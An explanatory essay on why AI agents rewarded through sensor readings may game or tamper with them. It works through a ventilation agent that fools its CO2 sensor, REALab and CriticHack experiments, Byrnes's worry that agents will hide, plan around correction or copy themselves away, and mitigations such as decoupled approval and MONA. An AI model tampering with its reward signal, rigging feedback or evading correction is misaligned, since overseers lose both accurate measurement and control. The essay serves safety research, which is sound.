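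Some states produce the same readings whatever the agent does. If two identical rooms share one damper and a meeting is in one of them, moving the meeting to the other room changes no reading under any setting. This would matter if one of the rooms were a nursery. The agent also can't distinguish air that contains carbon monoxide from air that doesn't, because none of its instruments respond to the gas.

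The designers could reward the agent for the average air quality across all the states that fit the sensor record. That may be the best they can do, but the average depends on how common each state is, and the agent's actions can change this.

A similar problem comes up outside ventilation. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one, but they are the same reward function, because the penalty applies only when someone detects the lie.

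### What the instruments leave out

More sensors would solve the meeting room problem, but they would not obviously solve a case where a robot presses on someone's chest hard enough to crack their ribs. The robot might be resuscitating the person, since chest compressions often break ribs, or it might be attacking them. The force sensors in its arm could record the same signal either way.

Other instruments would show some of the difference. A heart monitor would show whether the heart had stopped, and a camera would show whether the person had been lying unconscious before the robot touched them. Broken ribs are acceptable in resuscitation because the patient would probably have died without it, but instruments can't directly record that outcome because it didn't happen. A world model can forecast it, and the forecast is easy for a cardiac arrest because almost nobody recovers without help.

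Most cases are less clear, and even a perfect experiment may not settle them. Suppose 60% of patients survive with some treatment and 50% without it. The treatment could save 10% of patients and harm nobody, or it could save 50% and kill 40% who would otherwise have lived. The survival rates would be the same either way, so a model that learns them can predict outcomes well without knowing which patients the treatment harmed.

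Sensor readings may also fail to show whether a patient consented. An unconscious patient can't agree to anything, so doctors generally presume consent unless the patient refused resuscitation in advance. Two patients could have the same cardiac arrest and receive the same compressions, with no difference in their bodies or the room, even though one signed a refusal a year earlier. An agent could tell the two cases apart by looking up the refusal, but that is a written document rather than a sensor reading. Even the document is only a proxy for consent, because people change their minds and sometimes sign things under pressure.

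People also follow norms that they rarely write down, such as handing over a knife handle first, or treating a knife on a low table as an emergency when a toddler is in the room. A camera records the knife, the table and the toddler, but deciding whether the norm applies takes a judgement about the scene.

A learned model could probably infer much of this. An ambulance tends to arrive after a resuscitation and the police after an assault, so representing the two events differently would help a model predict video. The model could also learn norms from watching people, as the work on norms in video suggests. Inference can't overcome the limit described in the previous section, but that limit applies to fewer pairs of states when the agent can see, hear and look up more.

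But learning the difference gives a model no basis for ranking the ambulance above the police, as with Byrnes's watcher at the queue, so somebody still has to specify which outcome is good through labels, written rules or feedback. A language model could read a description of the scene and score it against written principles, a method developers already use to train language models. This might work quite well for the resuscitation case, but the goal would no longer come from sensor readings alone, because the judgement would come from human text. Byrnes thinks that any learned component inside the reward changes the form of gaming without eliminating it.

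### The dispute over two-level optimisation

Byrnes's main objection to Silver and Sutton concerns the reward functions available to their upper level. He pictures the user pressing "good" and "bad" buttons to set the weights on perhaps a hundred signals, such as body mass index and company profits, though he admits that this is a guess at what they mean. He argues that any reward function of this type, however cleverly chosen, would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible. An agent rewarded for heart rate, sleep and steps could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from switching it off. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years could amass money in the meantime, in case it proved useful, or bribe the examiner.

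The conclusion follows if every option is bad, so the dispute is about that premise. Byrnes supports it with examples he has constructed and challenges others to write down any reward function for human well-being so that he can show how an agent would exploit it. This is suggestive but not proof, and nobody has run the experiment on a sufficiently capable agent. Silver and Sutton's network could also represent far more than a weighted sum of a hundred signals. Its inputs include everything the user says to the agent.

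Byrnes thinks good reward functions probably exist, and *Reward Function Design* (2025) treats the social drives in the brain's reward function as an apparent proof. But he suspects that the brain's rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, not only on what they do and what happens next. If he is right, a network whose inputs cover only the user and the environment might lack information it needs, however large it is. Designers could also feed it the agent's internal activations, but they would then need to know what those activations mean, which is hard for the latent world models that LeCun favours.

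Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered him there. The chapter and Silver's interview also contain arguments for the proposal. In the interview, Silver was asked what would stop an agent from reducing someone's resting heart rate to zero. He answered that the person would signal discomfort first and the system would change the combination it was optimising. Silver and Sutton make the same point about the thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole world into paperclips, arguing that signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward well before that. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Silver also said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

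So the defence requires the system to replace each reward function before the agent has optimised it too far, but doesn't require any single one to be safe to maximise for ever. This argument is stronger than Byrnes's snake pit comparison suggests, because a reward function that would be disastrous after ten years of optimisation may be harmless for a week.

Byrnes agrees that developers can fix today's agents by watching what they do, switching them off and editing the reward, and he expects this to keep working for some time. But he argues that an agent that plans well enough will treat a coming correction as an obstacle and plan around it. It could behave well until it no longer had to, or copy itself somewhere the developers couldn't reach. A commenter suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable agents. Byrnes replied that he does expect companies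 to correct flagrant lying and cheating, but he worries about what an agent will do once it can hide.

Sutton and Byrnes also seem to want different things. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton argued at a 2023 event that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Someone who believes this may not accept Byrnes's demand that nobody build the agents until there is a reward function that keeps them considerate towards people.

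### What user feedback can correct

Feedback can correct some mistakes but not others, even when the agent doesn't plan around its users. It is good at correcting how goals are weighted. If the ventilation agent keeps the offices cold to save energy, people will complain, and the system can give comfort more weight. Feedback can also add information. A complaint from the meeting room is itself a reading, and it distinguishes the two buildings that the duct sensor could not.

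In that example, the complaint is useful because it includes a location. If the system receives only an average satisfaction score, it may learn from that feedback to put more weight on the duct reading, but no amount of weight on that reading will send air to the right room.

People can only complain about what they notice. Carbon dioxide has no smell, so someone it makes drowsy in a stuffy meeting may not identify the cause. Some harms take years to appear, and others fall on people who aren't users, such as neighbours disturbed by the fans at night. Silver and Sutton's correction by trial and error also requires that people can recover from the error. In the resuscitation case, a patient who didn't want to be revived can object only afterwards, and one who did want it but wasn't revived can never give feedback.

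Feedback also provides little information about situations that haven't come up yet. Many reward networks can assign the same rewards to everything the user has reacted to so far but different rewards to a plan that nobody has tried, and the feedback gives the system no reason to choose the right network.

The agent may also influence the feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) points out that when an agent learns its reward function while maximising it, human feedback becomes a target for optimisation. Suppose the ventilation agent decides when to ask people whether they care more about fresh air or about energy. If it asks on cold mornings, when nobody wants the dampers open, it will end up with the easier goal of saving energy. The paper calls a learning process riggable if the agent can steer it like this. A process is uninfluenceable if it only learns facts about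 the environment that the agent can't alter, such as the results of a survey that people filled in before the agent was switched on. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

Silver and Sutton's upper level would be influenceable by default, since the user reacts to what the agent does, and this is intended. The paper describes how to make any such process uninfluenceable by using the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. It compares this method with riggable and influenceable learning in experiments with simple simulated agents. In a real building, nobody observes this hypothetical feedback, so the agent has to estimate it with a model. The method also discards some of what Silver and Sutton value in feedback, because a user's surprise at something the agent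 has just done no longer changes the goal.

Designers could instead give the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might remove much of the incentive to take control of the user, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He notes that Google DeepMind researchers have studied a related technique called MONA, and that they regard effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger to avoid. Silver and Sutton want agents to find such strategies, which is why they object to having experts approve actions in advance. Requiring expert approval limits what the agent can achieve, but it also gives people a chance to stop a harmful plan before any sensor registers the harm.

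## Reward hacking through the sensor

Even when designers reward the right quantity, an agent may be able to corrupt the reading. The ventilation agent, for instance, could blow fresh air at its own sensor.

### Gaming, tampering and rewriting

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to distinguish the ways an agent can get reward it shouldn't. Arrows in these diagrams run from each variable to the variables it affects. Let $A_1$ be the agent's action, $S_2$ the state of the building afterwards, $O_2$ the sensor's reading and $R_2$ the reward. The variable $\Theta^O_2$ sets how the reading depends on the building's state, and $\Theta^R_2$ holds the settings of the reward function, such as its threshold.

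| Behaviour | Route from action to reward | Ventilation example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | Open the meeting room's damper |
| Gaming | $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | Shut that damper during a meeting, so the stale air never reaches the duct |
| Sensor tampering | $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | Blow fresh air at the sensor |
| Rewriting the reward function | $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ | Raise the threshold in the controller's settings |

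An agent has an incentive to influence a variable for the sake of reward only if the variable lies on a causal path from the agent's actions to the reward. Removing the path removes the incentive, but a path's existence doesn't mean the agent will use it. Gaming the reward follows the same causal path as good behaviour, so a causal diagram can't rule it out.

The border between gaming and sensor tampering is less clear than the table suggests. A carbon dioxide sensor with fresh air blowing over it still reports the gas around it correctly. Everitt and colleagues therefore look at how the reading relates to the features that matter for the task, here the air people breathe. The agent tampers if it pushes this relationship outside the range its designers intended. Ventilation agents are supposed to move dampers, so shutting one counts as gaming, but another designer might draw the line elsewhere.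 (They class sensor tampering as a variety of gaming, but the two call for different remedies.)

An agent can also change its reward function without access to the code, by influencing the user feedback that adjusts it.

### What the ventilation agent gains

Suppose the designers set the threshold at 800 ppm and charge one point for every 100 ppm above it and for every kilowatt-hour used:

$$r = -\frac{\max(0,\, c_{\text{sensor}} - 800)}{100} - E.$$

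In a hypothetical case, an agent can either ventilate a room properly or open a small bypass that sends outdoor air straight over the sensor.

| | Energy | Sensor | Room | Reward | Same formula applied to the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ventilation | 6 kWh | 800 ppm | 800 ppm | −6 | −6 |
| Fresh air at the sensor | 1 kWh | 600 ppm | 1,600 ppm | −1 | −9 |

The agent scores five points higher by tampering, although the result is three points worse by the designers' formula. If outdoor air contains 420 ppm of CO2, the bypass must supply about 85% of the air at the sensor to lower the reading to 600 ppm.

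A harsher penalty doesn't help. If the designers make the carbon dioxide penalty ten times larger, the formula applied to the room gives −81, but the agent still receives −1 because the reading is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 420 ppm changes the two rewards to −9.8 and −2.8, so the agent still gains by tampering.

The agent steers by the same sensor that determines its reward, so it loses information when it corrupts the reading. Everitt and colleagues point out that this weakens the incentive to tamper, and that giving the reward function a separate sensor removes this disincentive. In the example, the disincentive is very weak, because an agent that receives −1 at every step has no further use for accurate readings.

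### Why no agent can be sure to do well

It might seem that a clever enough agent could work out which rewards to distrust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that without further assumptions it can't. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. To this they add a corruption function $C$. In state $s$ the true reward is $\dot R(s)$, between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

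$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The model doesn't specify the cause of the corruption, so it covers all the kinds of reward hacking in the table. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy would have collected. The proof pairs each possible world with a twin in which the true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is changed so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Suppose it collects $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, where the best possible total is $M$ and the worst is $m$. In the twin it collects $t - G$, and the best possible total is $t - m$. The two regrets are

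$$M - G \quad \text{and} \quad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m,$$

which add up to $M - m$. At least one of them is therefore half of $M - m$ or more, whatever the agent does. Taking the pair of worlds with the largest gap, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Either the robot's high reward for showering or its reward for baking cakes may be false, and the rewards alone are not enough to tell which. This resembles the earlier result about readings that cannot be used to distinguish two states.

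In practice, designers can usually rule out most corruption functions, but modest assumptions don't prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which at most two states are actually corrupt, the agent can go to any state and stay there, and well-rewarded states are common. If 100 states might be corrupt, an ordinary reward-maximising agent can still lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 at every step. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do equally badly, because it cannot tell which evidence to distrust.

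A less ambitious agent does better. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, instead of going for the highest. With the best threshold, and at most $q$ corrupt states out of $|\mathcal{S}|$, its average regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}\right)^2,$$

or about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt. This relies on corrupt states being rare. An agent that can lower its sensor's reading with hundreds of combinations of fan and damper settings may not be in that position.

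### Simulated hands, movable blocks and a real robot arm

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early example, from 2017, of an agent exploiting a camera view. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand by having people judge, from a single viewpoint, whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be grasping something it hadn't touched. The case lies on the border between gaming and tampering because the camera worked as designed, but its image no longer showed whether the hand was holding the object.

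To study tampering more systematically, DeepMind researchers built REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores the reward as the distance between two blocks. Ordinary simulators send the reward through a channel the agent can't touch, as Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *REALab*. In this world, the agent is supposed to collect apples, but it can also change the reward it reads by pushing or carrying the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other also corrupts every reading after that.

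In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on a task with small apples worth 1 point each and a large apple worth 10 behind a door. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
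| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Reward supplied directly, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Supervisor's approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Supervisor's approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |

The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent with a direct reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental knocks. The detector initially caught all the tampering by an agent it hadn't been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to tamper without setting it off, and did so in 46% of episodes.

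*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) examines whether researchers can recognise tampering after it has happened. Its datasets contain measurements that may look good either because the desired outcome occurred or because something interfered with them. Simple detection techniques beat the baselines but left considerable room for improvement. The datasets consist of text, and Roger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built ones that closely match real-world tampering.

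In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer, a learned model that estimates from eight images whether a robot has followed an instruction. They used this estimate as the reward for training a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the arm failed and opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they based the reward on simulator data about what the arm had actually done, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

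They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training:

| Policy | Correct drawer opened | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's estimate | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

This is gaming, since nothing interfered with a camera. It would also be easy to miss, because the success rate went up and Robometer passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer failure, it did so only 54% of the time, little better than guessing. These failures were a small share of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

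The explanation of why training made them more common applies to other rewards too. If training limits how far a policy may stray from its starting point, the best policy reweights each possible run $\tau$ by its reward:

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, and a smaller $\beta$ allows more change. A type of run becomes more common if it scores higher than the runs it replaces. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scores far above the fumbling that makes up most failures, and it can become more common without scoring above successful runs. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three object arrangements would go wrong in a stacking task. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two.

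They also found a fix, which was to redraw a run's images before scoring it, with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. With this fix, wrong-drawer failures on the real arm came to 10.8%. The method requires a simulator that can redraw the scene, and it removes only the reward for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns more generally that a reward model can be accurate on existing records and still be unreliable once training takes a robot into new states.

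*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) cites several reports of reward hacking in language models that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. Its experiments include simulated sensor faults. A four-legged robot gets a false bonus when it moves forward with enough contact force to overload its motion sensor, and a running robot gets one when it moves fast with its front low. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents learned to exploit these bonuses.

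None of these experiments trained an agent on a reward from a physical sensor. Luo and colleagues used a real robot arm, but its reward came from simulated images. The case that sensor-trained agents will tamper with real instruments therefore rests on simulations and reasoning about incentives.

### Whether a learning agent would try the trick

A continual learner can turn one successful trick into a habit, but Byrnes, who is otherwise pessimistic about such agents, thinks it may choose not to try the trick at all. An agent that plans with a learned value function judges each plan by its current values, which it learned from past experience that doesn't include the trick. He compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug because they understand how it works.

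Byrnes gives the example of an agent that gets reward whenever somebody presses a red button. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and may try to take control of it. It could also open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, but that would destroy the thing it values, so it may not want to, even if it knows that reward would follow. A reader objected that this requires the agent to be exactly clever enough. A dull agent would be satisfied with a video of someone pressing the button, and a slightly cleverer one might start to care about the wire. Byrnes replied that a video brings no reward, so a continual learner would soon lose interest in it. He agrees that an agent that shorted the wire even once would want to do it again.

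This argument seems stronger for rewriting the reward function than for tampering with a sensor. If the ventilation agent has never opened the bypass, fresh air in the room and low readings have always occurred together, so it could have learned to value either one. An agent that values fresh rooms will rate the bypass at about −9 and leave it closed, while one that values low readings will rate it at −1 and open it deliberately. The agent receives the reading as a direct input but not the state of the room's air, so it is at least as likely to learn to value low readings. The outcome then depends on goal misgeneralisation, and nobody can predict it from the reward function alone.

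The other side argues that the agent will find the trick through exploration, without needing to choose it. Learning agents sometimes try actions at random, and Kumar and colleagues say an accident is more likely when one action can have large effects, and also when the task requires the agent to handle the same things that carry the feedback. The ventilation agent meets the second condition, since the air it moves is the air the sensor measures.

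A rough calculation shows what this could amount to. Suppose the agent chooses a setting every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, and that one setting in 10,000 happens to open the bypass. The chance of at least one accident in a year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{52{,}560} \approx 99.5\%.$$

One accident may not be enough. If the agent starts by rating the bypass at −9 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the observed reward of −1 each time, then after $n$ accidents the estimate is

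$$-1 - 8 \times 0.9^n.$$

The agent's estimate of the bypass's value passes −6, the value of honest ventilation, at the fifth accident. From then on, the agent chooses the bypass on purpose. At these rates, there is about a 60% chance of five accidents within the year. An agent that stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly, as many do, could reach that point after fewer accidents.

Opryshko and colleagues designed the false bonuses in their three robot tasks so that random actions would rarely trigger them, but ordinary learners still ended up exploiting them. This is some evidence that agents find exploits through exploration. It doesn't test the agent Byrnes has in mind, because these learners don't plan with a world model and so couldn't have foreseen the exploit and decided against it. Byrnes's agent might also notice where an accident could happen and avoid exploring there.

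### Redundant sensors

The most obvious remedy is to install more sensors, and a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 suggests how many. Suppose the agent can learn a state's reward from other states as well as from the state itself, and at most $q$ of these sources are corrupt. With more than $2q$ sources, the majority is always right. One source that designers know to be sound is also enough, however many others are corrupt. The theorem is about states, but the same counting argument applies to sensors. If at most two of the sensors measuring the same air can be wrong, five are enough for the majority to be right.

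The weak point is the limit $q$. It is reasonable for independent faults, but an agent that gains from wrong readings can keep tampering until it has corrupted a majority of the sensors. Suppose the building has $n$ sensors, blowing fresh air at each takes 1 kWh, and the designers use the highest reading. Tampering with all of them gives the agent a reward of $-n$, and honest ventilation gives it −6. The designers would need at least seven sensors for honest ventilation to get the higher reward. If they used the median of five sensors, the agent would only have to tamper with three, for a reward of −3.

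Using the highest reading makes tampering harder but makes the system more sensitive to ordinary faults. If one sensor drifts upwards by 200 ppm, the agent will waste energy ventilating a room that doesn't need it. Using the median avoids this problem. Designers therefore have to decide whether tampering or sensor faults are the greater concern.

It may be better to put one sensor where the agent can't affect it. Kumar and colleagues compare this to computer security, and note that robotics laboratories often keep the robot physically separate from the machines that compute its reward. An inspector with a handheld meter serves the same purpose, but this takes the inspector's time. A sensor that has to measure the air the agent controls is harder to isolate. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that they don't expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find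 a way around most defences.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

Designers can also try to remove the agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function. An agent normally evaluates such a change by the rewards that the new function would give it. It could instead score every predicted future with its current function. Raising the carbon dioxide threshold would then gain the agent nothing, because it would still score the resulting air by the old threshold.

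Everitt and colleagues illustrate a side effect of this with a small grid world. The agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and a user will correct it to favour diamonds if the agent passes by. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks. The reasoning that leads it to protect its reward function from tampering also leads it to protect the function's mistakes. An agent that plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

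Neither version prevents sensor tampering if the reward function scores sensor readings. The current function gives the bypass −1 and ventilating the room −6, so the agent opens the bypass without changing the function. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest applying the function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead. If the agent knows the room is at 1,600 ppm, the function would give the bypass −9. For this to work, the readings must at least sometimes reveal the state of the room, and the reward function must interpret the agent's internal representation correctly, which is hard with latent world models.

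Opryshko and colleagues turned a related idea into a working algorithm that checks experiences before the agent learns from them. When a reward differs from what the agent's reward model predicted, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent, trains one with the new experience and one without it, and scores both using the agent's current estimate of return. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. In the ventilation example, if the current estimate already gave stale rooms a low score, an accidental opening of the bypass would fail this test, and five accidents would have no more effect than one.

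They tested it on four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. It performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws. Agents that stopped learning after their initial training did much worse on the robot tasks, so the checks achieved more than freezing the agent would have.

The method needs initial data without any reward hacking, or the agent has no basis for rejecting it. Each check takes two extra rounds of training and a set of simulated runs. In most experiments, the algorithm used the simulator's true dynamics for those runs. In a task where a bucket makes dry tomatoes look watered, the researchers supplied a model whose predictions the bucket couldn't distort. A building's designers have nothing equivalent. The algorithm also resets the environment after it rejects an experience, which is impossible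 with a sensor stream.

### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action that corrupts the feedback also receives the corrupted feedback. Uesato and colleagues break this link by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, $a$, and asks a supervisor how good the other, $k$, would have been. The supervisor's answer makes only $k$ more or less likely.

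Suppose that carrying out $a$ leads to a state $s'$ that adds a fixed amount $c_{s'}$ to whatever the supervisor reports. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's honest approval, the average update to the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

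The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to one. So tampering makes the feedback noisier but doesn't push the policy towards more tampering. In the REALab experiment, this reduced tampering from 18% of episodes to 6%, the same as for the agent with a direct reward.

The result requires the corruption to add the same amount to the rating of whichever action the agent queries. An action that improves only its own ratings would violate this assumption, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. In their experiments, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, and the agents took around 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

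An agent that learns from sensors faces a more basic difficulty. A carbon dioxide sensor can measure what happened after the agent opened the bypass, but not what would have happened if the agent had opened the meeting room's damper. Somebody has to judge the second action without seeing its results, which is the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid. The method therefore protects the feedback but makes the reward much less grounded in measured results.

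### Short horizons with human approval

Some tampering requires preparation that brings no reward until later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a technique meant to prevent this. The agent optimises only the immediate reward for each step, and a supervisor who considers longer-term effects adds reward for steps that seem sensible. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if the supervisor approves of each step.

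MONA was tested on three tasks: writing code that has to pass tests, deciding on loan applications, and Camera Dropbox. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes the third as a clean analogue of sensor tampering, since the agent can block a camera and then score twice. The paper reproduced the original difference between ordinary training and MONA, and began to test approval from learned models in place of the original signal, because constructing good approval is still an open problem.

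The ventilation agent shows both what the technique can do and where it stops. Suppose the agent has to spend one step setting up the bypass, at a reward of −8, and then receives −1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest ventilation has a return of

$$\frac{-6}{1 - 0.9} = -60,$$

and the bypass has a return of

$$-8 + 0.9 \times \frac{-1}{1 - 0.9} = -17.$$

An ordinary agent therefore sets up the bypass. An agent that looks only at the next step doesn't, because setting it up gives −8 and leaving it gives −6. But if the bypass is already there, the agent uses it, because using it gives −1 instead of −6. Uesato and colleagues saw the same pattern in REALab, where agents that optimised approval one step at a time left the blocks alone until collecting apples brought them close.

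When tampering increases reward immediately, preventing it depends entirely on the supervisor recognising the bypass and marking it down by more than five points. The supervisor must also foresee the benefits of actual ventilation, which arrive too late for a short-sighted agent to consider.

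## Distribution shift in deployed monitoring models

Readings can also mislead an agent when nobody has tampered with the sensor. A yoga studio might rent one floor of the ventilation agent's office building, or the agent's carbon dioxide sensor might age. In both cases, the agent would receive data unlike its training data. Little direct evidence exists on how agents trained on sensor streams cope with this. The best evidence comes from monitoring models, predictors that raise an alert when they detect something such as an infection or a gun.

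### Four kinds of shift

Suppose a model estimates from the duct reading $x$ whether the meeting room is stale, an outcome written $y$. Let $z$ be the true concentration of carbon dioxide at the sensor. The data can change in four ways:

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | High readings become more common, but each reading means what it did before |
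| Frequency of the outcome, $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | Meetings become more common, but stale and fresh rooms produce the same readings as before |
| Relation between input and outcome, $p(y \mid x)$ | Possibly $p(x)$ | Builders reroute the meeting room's air so that it bypasses the duct |
| The sensor, $p(x \mid z)$ | $p(z, y)$ | The sensor ages and reads 100 ppm too low |

A faulty sensor usually changes the relation between input and outcome too, because a reading of 700 now means what 800 used to mean. Sensor faults still have their own row because engineers can correct them by recalibrating the sensor, while a rerouted duct requires a new model.

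These shifts affect measures of accuracy differently. Researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common the cases are, but the share of alerts that are right does. If a model catches a fraction $s$ of true cases, correctly ignores a fraction $c$ of non-cases, and a fraction $\pi$ of all cases are true, that share is

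$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

With sensitivity $s = 0.6$ and specificity $c = 0.95$, 57% of alerts are correct when 10% of cases are positive, but only 11% are correct when 1% of cases are positive. The model distinguishes positive from negative cases equally well in both situations.

### Where the changes come from

Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change that an agent can face after deployment. One is the agent's own actions, which shape what it observes later. Another is environmental change that the agent doesn't control, such as the seasons, new regulations or ageing hardware. Sensor drift falls into this second category.

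Their third source is evolving goals. If the building's owners start to care more about energy, the right setting for the dampers changes even though the air and the sensors behave as before. No row in the table covers this, because the change is in the reward.

The last is emergent novelty, sequences of actions and observations that never came up in training. Behdin and colleagues consider this inevitable because the world is more complex than anything an agent can represent. They worry most about rare events with very bad outcomes, which an agent may treat as impossible. A fixed policy is good enough only in a small environment, as with a checkers program that has solved the game.

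For robots trained in simulation, changes in the environment are rated the main problem. Friction and mass are hard to model precisely, parts wear out, and real sensors have delays and noise that the simulator lacks. A monitoring model takes no actions, so it is a better guide to this kind of change than to changes an agent causes.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

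This model uses hospital records, which are only partly physical measurements. Its inputs include demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). A blood test is a physical measurement, but it is in the record only because somebody ordered it, and a prescription records a doctor's decision. The model is therefore an imperfect stand-in for one trained on a sensor stream.

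Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own institution and got 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026, *From Algorithm to Bedside*).

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined 11 such results in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and got 0.65, with individual results ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The evidence is narrower than 11 results would suggest, because nine come from a single study of networked hospitals and the other two are from Michigan and cover overlapping periods.

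In the networked hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A higher rate of sepsis can't lower the AUROC by itself, so a more likely explanation is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

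#### Antibiotics as a predictor

The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so this input partly reveals the answer, a problem known as label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on what doctors already suspected. They scored it three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

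| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Those that also came before staff ordered any test or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% |

The model did no better than guessing before staff had acted, which is when an alert is most useful. Some of the drop in performance may reflect how little information the record contains that early. But in 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered something before the patient met the criteria, so a model could score well by relying on those orders.

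The mismatch is between the moments that make the model look accurate and the moments when people need it. It can occur even if the hospital and its patients haven't changed, so it isn't distribution shift in the usual sense.

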